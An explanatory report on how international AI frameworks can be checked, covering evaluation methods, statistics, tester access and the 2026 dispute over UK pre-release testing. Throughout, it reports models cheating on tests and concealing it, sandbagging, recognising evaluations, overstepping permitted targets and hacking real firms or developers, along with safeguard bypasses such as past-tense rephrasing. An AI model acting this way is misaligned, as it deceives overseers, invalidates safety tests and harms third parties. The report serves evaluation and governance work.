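# Testing and verification capacity for international AI governance, and how to pay for it

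## What do international AI frameworks need someone to check?

International AI frameworks are the laws, treaties, company pledges and scientific bodies that governments use to try to manage the risks of AI across borders. Most are less than three years old, and most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies in a few countries build these models, but people use them nearly everywhere. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous, or whether its developer kept a promise, therefore often has to find out what happened inside a private company abroad.

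Checking whether a promise has been kept takes capacity, meaning people, legal rights, computers and money, and the amount depends on the promise. A reader can check a pledge to publish a document, but checking a pledge not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon takes biologists, engineers, access to the model before release, and somebody willing to act on a bad result.

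### Evaluation, audit and verification

An evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might give a model two hundred hacking exercises and count how many it solves. When people or programs deliberately look for failures and ways to misuse the system, this is usually called red teaming.

An audit is an outside review of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Suppose a developer's safety policy requires a committee to approve every release. An auditor reads the minutes, interviews the staff and reports whether the committee approved each one, and may do all this without examining the model itself.

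Verification means checking that a company or state has done what it said it would do or has a duty to do. For example, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice on AI promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it. An official could verify this by comparing the date on the report with internal messages that show when the company learned of the breach. Verification often draws on evaluations and audits, but whether a company has kept its promises is a separate question from whether its model is dangerous.

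The distinction has started to shape policy proposals. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group with contributors from several continents, recommends that countries coordinate evaluation so that results are comparable. It separately recommends that they coordinate verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments and track them over time.

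### What each framework asks, and of whom

The heaviest testing duty is in the EU's AI Act and falls on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission explains this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact. *Article 55* requires these companies to evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods and to document their adversarial testing. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, emphasises testing before a model first goes on the market and allows either in-house or independent testers.

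The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By 1 September the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies, which are located across the world according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). This reach makes the European law an international framework in practice.

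Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies have to show it some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI for the safety and security chapter only. Meta is not listed. According to the Code's opening page, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

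Companies made a looser, legally non-binding set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists 16 original signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if nothing could keep its risks below the thresholds.

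The Seoul promises are awkward to check because each company writes its own thresholds and may change its approach later, as long as it explains the change publicly. A checker must first work out which version of the thresholds applied on the day of release, and can then find out whether the company stayed within them. Even if it did, that doesn't show the thresholds were sensible.

The easy part to check is whether a company has published the framework it promised. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, covered twenty companies in December 2025. Twelve had published a framework and six had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter reading. Its press release,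 *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), accused most of the original signatories of missing at least one component of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which METR counts among the publishers. Both can be right, because a company can publish late or leave out part of what it promised.

The United Nations works less directly with the companies. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel as having a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments discussed it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue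 on AI Governance. The second Dialogue follows in New York in May 2027.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue requires anyone to test anything. Of their work, only the panel's factual claims about what AI can do and what harm it causes can be tested. According to Mila, the Montreal institute founded by the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, the panel relies on consultations and contact with scientists for evidence. The panel will have poor material to work from if companies and institutes don't publish good evaluations.

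The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Five more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

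The agreement is a treaty between states, but the ministry's account of it consists of aims, such as international cooperation and AI development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The account mentions no duty to test models or let anyone inspect them. The organisation could take on such work later, but a tester could currently check little in its published aims.

### From obligation to capacity

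The table traces individual obligations from the framework text to the capacity needed to check them. The frameworks spell out few of the entries in the last three columns, so most are inferred from the obligations.

| Obligation | Does it bind? | Question to answer | Evidence | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code: evaluate a model before release | The Act binds providers; signing the Code is voluntary | Does the model make a serious attack easier, and would the tests have shown it? | Test results, sample transcripts, a repeat by outsiders | Subject experts, engineers, access to the model, computing power |
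| EU AI Act and Code: report serious incidents, a cybersecurity breach within five days | The Act requires reports; the five-day limit comes from the Code | When did the company learn of the breach, and when did it report? | Internal logs and messages, the report, victims' accounts | Investigators with a legal right to see records |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | No | Does a framework exist, with thresholds in it? | Public documents | A few careful readers |
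| Seoul: deploy no model whose risks exceed the thresholds | No | Did this model cross the company's own threshold? | The framework in force at release, test results, records of the decision | The same testing capacity as for the EU duty, plus the company's consent |
| UN panel: give governments a sound scientific account of AI | No | Do the panel's findings hold up? | The studies behind them, repeat tests | Independent scientists, open data |
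| World AI Cooperation Organization: promote safe and fair AI | A treaty, but with broad aims | None yet that a test could settle | Later decisions by members | Unknown until members accept specific duties |

More testing capacity would not help with the last row, because the obligation is too vague for even better testers to check. What to check under the Seoul threshold is fairly clear, but the commitment is voluntary, so the checker has no right of access. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

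Few governments could supply everything in the right-hand column on their own. Nine countries and the EU already exchange testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members.

### Four conditions for an effective framework

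Checking is worth paying for if it can change what a company or a state does. An effective framework therefore meets four conditions. The evidence must be valid, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to and the result carries over to real use. It must arrive in time for the decision it should inform. It must come from someone independent of the party under scrutiny. Finally, somebody must have the duty or the power to respond to a bad result. Failing one condition can make the other three useless. For example, an excellent independent test can't prevent an irreversible release if it arrives a month later.

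The EU duty to evaluate a model before release is a good example because the Code is more detailed than the other frameworks. Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen.

The European Commission's Code sets a high standard for validity. Testers need to run enough trials to rule out luck and keep the test questions out of the model's training data. They should document how their exercise differs from a real attempt to make a pathogen, and another team should be able to repeat the work with consistent results. They also have to match likely attackers in elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. The company then files a Model Report with the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models. The report includes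 at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which officials can use to see whether the model failed at a task or refused it.

Practice lags behind this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which weakens their results. They also object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" roughly as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, but the evaluator and the company still have to agree on what access qualifies.

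The Code looks weakest on timing. It gives 20 business days as an example of a reasonable period for most evaluations, and it requires the company to finish its full assessment before release. But the company need not give the AI Office its Model Report until the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. A company that reports later must provide an interim report, but this need only contain its reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The full test results and the outside evaluators' reports can follow in the Model Report.

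In the pathogen case, the company would have the evidence in time, but the regulator might not see it until three weeks after the public got the model. That may be tolerable when the company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. It is much worse for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run the parameters and nobody can recall the copies. The deadline for the first Model Report also depends on release, so a company could use a new model in-house for months before the report was due, although it must run lighter tests throughout development.

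The Code requires a company to use independent outside evaluators alongside its own team, with two exceptions. Independent evaluators must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and must reach conclusions free of its control. The company is exempt if the new model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe, or if the company searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company may go ahead without outsiders, provided it takes the added uncertainty into account in its own judgement. A shortage of qualified evaluators therefore weakens the requirement. Such a shortage is easy to imagine for biology tests, which need rare skills and good security. The definition also does not settle whether a testing fee from the company amounts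 to financial dependence.

The last condition is that companies act on the results. Under the Code, a company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", but it must set them out in its framework, with measurable risk tiers for dangers such as biological weapons and a safety margin for error. This makes a test result that crosses a tier hard to dismiss, at least if the tier was defined specifically.

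Someone outside the company must be able to step in when it explains away a bad test result. In 2024, ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quoted critics of the Seoul pledges who called evaluation "meaningless without the necessary enforcement powers" to stop a dangerous release. The EU has since acquired such powers, including fines and recalls, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

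In October 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. Until someone settles that, the AI Office would not know what it may do in response, even with complete evidence of what the agents did.

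## How is an advanced AI model tested, and when can the result be trusted?

Two competent teams can test the same model for the same danger and get quite different scores, because one team picks harder tasks, gets better performance out of the model or grades more strictly. Government testing bodies have therefore begun to write down good practice. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed the points on which members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this consensus "preliminary" in its account of the list, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Network's longer guide, *Best Practice*, followed in July. It is written for outside evaluators and mostly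 covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers.

### From threat model to report

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that would let a person without hacking skills break into the network of a mid-sized company. An outside testing body has to find out whether a new model would do that. This example is hypothetical, but its steps follow the Network's guide wherever the guide covers them.

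The testers start with a threat model, a short account of who might do the harm and how. Here the attacker has ordinary computer skills, a free week and a few hundred dollars, and the target runs common software with some known security holes. A model that could find unknown flaws in a bank's defences would also be alarming, but testing for that ability would require a different test. Network members have not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a threat model, since some only measure performance on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. But it is hard to see how anyone could choose the tasks for testing a safety threshold without a threat model.

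Next, the testers define what they are measuring. The Network asks for a precise definition, fixed in advance, that states what the test excludes and separates the skill into its parts. An intruder, for example, has to find a way in, gain an administrator's rights and avoid detection. If the practice networks have no alarms, the test can't measure stealth, and the testers have to say so in their report.

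Next, the testers check the tasks. Suppose they have 125 practice networks, each with a secret file that only a successful intruder could read. They inspect the networks by hand and check that some are easy and some hard, because they can't compare models using a test that every model passes or every model fails. They also want the networks to vary, so that one quirk shared by many of them doesn't skew the result. The guide is for testers using existing tasks and doesn't cover how to build new ones.

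The testers then try to draw out the model's abilities, a step called elicitation. They rewrite instructions that the model misreads, give it standard hacking tools and raise its reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation it uses before answering. They also switch off the safeguards if the developer allows it, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. The February consensus lets testers aim either for the best performance they can get or for performance in ordinary use, depending on their purpose. A test of a danger threshold needs the best performance they can get, or at least the best that the attacker in the threat model could get.

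If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on particular networks, its score on those networks no longer predicts its score on others. The guide calls this one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, typically 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score. With 125 networks, testers could use 4 for first experiments, 91 for tuning and 30 for the final score. They would not look at the last 30 until they had finished tuning.

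A model can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next with identical settings. Some of this variation remains even at "temperature zero", the setting that makes output as predictable as possible, partly because of how a provider groups its users' requests. The testers therefore run the model ten times on each of the final 30 networks, 300 runs in all. They do a small trial first to catch bugs that could waste the money spent on the full set.

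A program can score most of this work by checking whether the model returned the contents of the secret file. Other tasks, such as writing a deceptive email to an employee, have no single right answer. For those, the testers can have a second language model grade the answers using a detailed marking scheme, and compare a sample of its grades with those of human experts.

A success rate of 10% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same networks. The testers could have professional security staff attempt them, along with novices who have only a search engine. A human uplift study would check the developer's promise more directly, by comparing how far novices get with the model and how far other novices get without it. The Network's guide does not cover uplift studies.

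Finally, the testers report the score with a margin of error. They name the exact model version and the provider that ran it, and describe the settings they tried and discarded. They keep full logs so that others can check the conclusion. According to the February consensus, a report should describe each evaluation separately and give the main findings in words that non-specialists understand. The guide also recommends preregistration, in which testers agree on the experiments and draft the form of the report before they get the model, because this makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

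The February discussions left five questions about these steps open: whether evaluations should use risk models, what evaluators should prioritise when money is short, what they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems. Members have since published a round of papers on three of these questions, but not on risk models or report templates. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the papers. The French institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision the work will inform and which results would change it, and to start with light tests. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to be open about purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive biological or cyber datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. That seems sensible, though it means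 that only trusted testers can fully repeat the most important evaluations.

The guide also leaves out how to interpret the results. It can help a testing body arrive at a figure of, say, 4%, but it doesn't explain how a regulator could decide whether that is too dangerous.

### Capability, safeguards, behaviour and whole systems

The hacking example is a capability test, which measures what the model can do once testers have dealt with its refusals. A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get harmful help from the version the public will use, with its refusal training and filters in place. Red teamers might rephrase a request, split it into innocent-looking steps or claim to be security researchers. A model can look dangerous on one test and safe on the other. For example, a very capable model may have filters that stop nearly every novice. The capability result deserves more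 weight for an open-weight model, because users can remove much of its safety training.

Behavioural tests, which the Network calls propensity evaluations, measure how likely a model is to act in a certain way. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes one that followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives the model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Such a test measures whether the model oversteps without being asked, so the usual kind of elicitation would spoil it. The tester has to imitate ordinary conditions, which is harder than it sounds.

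Customers usually use a model as part of a system that may include tools, stored files, permissions and filters. An agent can take hundreds of steps within such a system. Testers have to examine those steps as well as the outcome, since an agent may finish a task correctly after deleting something it should not have touched. In its paper on testing systems, the Singapore institute recommends realistic test environments, measures of both the result and how the agent reached it, and scoring by a mix of rules, language models and people.

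The July guide does not cover questions about safeguards or behaviour, or most questions specific to agents, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. Agents are next on the Network's agenda. For now, the Network's detailed common guidance covers the most settled kind of test, while incidents such as those the EU's AI Office is reportedly investigating involve agents.

### What a run of failures can rule out

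A model that fails all 30 of 30 independent runs could still be able to break in. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. At a true rate of 5%, that chance is about 21%, so about one such test in five would record no successes.

Statisticians usually rule out success rates that would make the observed result very unlikely, with a cut-off of 5%. If a model's success rate is p, the probability that it never succeeds in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. When a test records no successes, setting this probability equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

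| Independent runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With more than about 30 runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, so lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many runs.

A law might bar the release of any model that breaks into a typical company network in more than 1% of attempts. Thirty runs without a break-in would not show compliance, because that result is compatible with a rate nine times the limit. The developer would need 299 runs without a break-in. One break-in in 300 runs would push the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the developer would fail to show compliance. A regulator who had to prove a breach would need at least seven break-ins in 300 runs. With one to six, neither side could prove its case, so the law has to specify which side bears the burden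 of proof.

It also has to define what counts as an attempt. An attacker who succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once in 100 tries, so a limit per attempt may be far too generous if attempts are easy to repeat. Testers use a related measure, "pass@k", which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A report that gives only the per-attempt rate or only pass@k can easily mislead.

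Few company frameworks give a number to compare these bounds with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with guidance from over 100 experts, found that the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Some developers, such as xAI, set limits on benchmark scores. These limits are easy to check, but someone still has to argue that the scores are evidence about harm.

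The arithmetic above assumes that the runs are independent. In the hacking example they are not, because the 300 runs cover only 30 networks, with ten runs on each. In the extreme case, the model either always or never solves a given network, so the nine repeats add no information. The 300 runs then count as only 30 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1% back to 9.5%. Real cases lie between these extremes. To estimate the equivalent number of independent runs, survey statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per task and r, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the outcomes on the same task are. If r is 0.5 in the hacking example, the 300 runs count as about 55, which gives an upper bound of roughly 5%.

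If a test produces no successes, the testers can't estimate r, because every network gives the same result. They have to use a value from earlier models or easier tasks, or assume the worst case. Adding new networks helps more than repeating runs on the same ones, provided the new networks differ. Thirty copies of the same office network with different company names are closer to one task than to thirty. Even when the networks vary, all 300 runs share the same prompt and tools, so a bad prompt may make every run fail, and no formula corrects for that.

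The 0% failure rate for GPT-6 Astra should be read alongside the table, because zero failures in 3,000 runs would be stronger evidence of reliability than zero in 30. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When the score itself is wrong

Statistical methods can account for chance, but a test can also have flaws that more runs will not fix. The most worrying in a safety test is weak elicitation, or failing to draw out what a model can do, because it makes a dangerous model look safe. The same prompt may suit one model and confuse another, so the Network's approach is to keep the grading identical but let the prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Testers can also check whether additional effort still raises the score. If it does, they have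 not found the limit of the model's abilities, and a more patient attacker may get further.

Sometimes a model scores poorly because of the copy being tested. A provider may store the parameters at lower precision to save memory, or cut the amount of text the model can take in. The guide therefore advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. A model may also underperform in a way that looks deliberate, which is known as sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed this in experiments.

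If a benchmark's answers leak into a model's training data, the model will score higher than its ability warrants. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the questions were any good. Multiple-choice questions can inflate scores even without a leak, because models sometimes find the right option through shortcuts.

A test becomes saturated when the leading models all score too close to the top for it to distinguish them. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. On its hardest level, Tier 4, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The test had become nearly useless for ranking the best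 models within 14 months. A law that named a particular benchmark could become outdated just as fast. When a test of a dangerous skill is saturated, it can show that a model has at least the skill the test requires, but it can no longer show that the model is below the dangerous level, so someone has to build a harder test.

Models also get high scores by cheating. They may find the answers online, disable the check that grades them or pick up a solution left in the test environment. When UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks in 2026, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating may be becoming less common. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic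 are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

One remedy can undermine another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models had a weak tendency to exploit flaws in a task more often at higher reasoning effort. Testers who raise the effort to draw out more of a model's abilities may therefore also get more false successes. The Network recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment and reading the transcripts. In the hacking example, someone has to check that the model got the secret file by breaking in.

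Automated scoring introduces errors that matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of runs, and the automated judge wrongly passes 3% of failures and misses 20% of successes. The reported success rate will be about 3.8%, and nearly four out of five reported successes will be false. A judge that never passes a failure but misses 20% of successes will understate the success rate. If it finds no successes in 300 runs, the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.2%, compared with 1% for a judge that makes no errors. When successes are rare, people can check every reported success and a sample of the reported failures in each language the test uses.

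For larger volumes, the guide mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human grades to correct a large set of machine grades. It also warns that automation can distort the choice of tasks, because testers drift towards tasks that a machine can grade. A task involving a secret file is easy to grade, but whether a novice would have understood the model's instructions may matter more for the developer's promise.

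### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. Many models can tell the two apart, at least when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Within each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. The real-use records came from public sources and may not match any company's traffic.

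Asking a model directly whether a record comes from a test gives something close to an upper limit on how often it recognizes tests, because a model that can sort records on request may never do so on its own. Counting how often models mention being tested gives a lower limit, because they can notice a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined had an internal signal that separates test prompts from real ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to near US levels within months. The finding came from Neo Research and covers models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

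A model's awareness that it is being tested spoils the result only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

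Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The added line also hints at what the test measures, which may partly explain why the result differs from OpenAI's.

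Anthropic's figures suggest that test recognition is a growing concern. In 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how much the choices changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because 43% could mean many trivial changes or a few that matter. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour so far.

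*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the tests. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal signals and got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internal workings, known as white-box access. Testers without it can still compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use, if the company shares them. The Network asks testers to report any recognition a model expresses and discuss how it affects the result, but treats unexpressed recognition as an open research problem.

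### What a good test can establish

A success that the testers have checked is strong evidence of what a model can do. If the model broke into a practice network without cheating, it can do so under those conditions, even if later attempts fail. That doesn't show that a novice using the model could break into a real company's network while staff are watching for intruders. Showing that requires an uplift study or an argument, and the testers' report should state which one it relies on.

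Failures support only the much narrower claim that the success rate is probably below some bound with these tasks, this elicitation and this many runs. Bengio and colleagues say that finding no risks through red teaming does not mean the risks are low, since flaws often escape detection, especially when testers have limited access or resources. They also describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. In one study they cite, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every use. In another case, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

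An inconclusive test can still be useful if somebody has decided beforehand how to respond to it. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies treated this doubt as a reason for caution, and the imaginary 1% law would have to state explicitly whether to do the same.

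Test results also need revising when new facts emerge. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

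## What access and legal powers do testers need?

In the hacking example, the testers needed the developer's permission to switch off the model's refusals. They would also need permission to look inside the model or see records of real use. A testing body therefore needs either the company's consent or a legal right to demand access. The UK has relied on companies' consent since 2023. The EU gained legal powers to compel companies to cooperate in August 2026, and has so far used them only to ask questions.

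### Levels of access

Testers' access ranges from using a model as any customer would to reading the company's own files. The frameworks set no common scale, so the four levels in the table are a simplification.

| Level | What testers get | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product with its filters and refusals | How hard is it to get harmful help from the version people use? | Whether a failure comes from weak skills or good filters |
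| Version without safeguards | The same model with filters off and fewer refusals | What could the model do for an attacker who got past the safeguards? | Whether the model is holding back, and why it behaves as it does |
| Model internals | The parameters and internal signals, and the chance to retrain the model | Does it recognise tests? How easily can someone remove its safety training? | What it learned from, and what the company knew |
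| Training and company records | Training data, logs, internal test results, records of decisions | Did test questions leak into training? Did the company keep its promises? | Abilities that nobody has tested |

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate the difference between the first two levels. According to Quartz (2026), they share an underlying architecture, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, runs without some of these limits. If Fable 5 fails at a hacking task, the model may lack the skill or a classifier may have blocked the answer. Running the same task on Mythos 5 would help testers determine which.

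Unfiltered versions can also reveal behaviour that customers might never see. In July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models, including Mythos 5 without safety filters, through 122 attempts on two practice networks. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts, and Mythos 5 targeted real software developers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The missing filters may not fully explain this behaviour. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, notes that UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not actively monitored them.

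Testers most need access to a model's internals when they suspect that it is behaving differently because it recognises the test. With that access, they can adjust the model's internal signals and test it again. UK AISI mentions in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that part of its research on model transparency requires the parameters. A company can allow some of this work without handing over the parameters, for example by running the testers' code on its own servers. This lowers the risk of theft but also lets the company see what the testers are looking for.

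The level of access a tester needs depends on the question being asked. An official checking whether a company reported a breach on time needs only the company's records. A team measuring how well safeguards hold can do much of its work through the public interface. Each additional person with access to the parameters adds a security risk, so it makes sense for testers to request only the access their question requires.

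### How early access has to begin

Suppose a full evaluation takes 20 business days, the example period in the EU's code of practice. Suppose also that the testers then need 5 days to write up their findings, the company needs 10 to fix a weakness, and the testers need another 10 to check the fix. The testers would need access 45 business days, or nine weeks, before release. The last three figures are assumptions, but even with faster repairs, a company that shares its model a week before launch leaves little time to act on the results.

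The model may not be finished nine weeks before release. In April 2026, UK AISI tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before its release. The preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. UK AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which did better and became the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. A reassuring result from an early version could likewise be out of date by release. Testers could do the long evaluation early and run a shorter one on the final version, if the company has agreed to give them both versions.

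Testers can answer some questions much faster. UK AISI's red team bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Even a day of access can expose a weak safeguard. Failing to break the safeguards in so short a time would have been much weaker evidence about their strength.

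### The 2026 dispute over British access

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. For most of the institute's first three years, the main worry was that a company might refuse access, but in 2026 it became clear that the US government could also obstruct it.

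The US government had been tightening control over American models for some months. In June it imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that cut off foreign users, and in July it lifted those on Fable 5, according to The Next Web. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases by private companies.

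On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, although comparable US organisations did get access. At that point it could still have been an isolated decision, since UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier.

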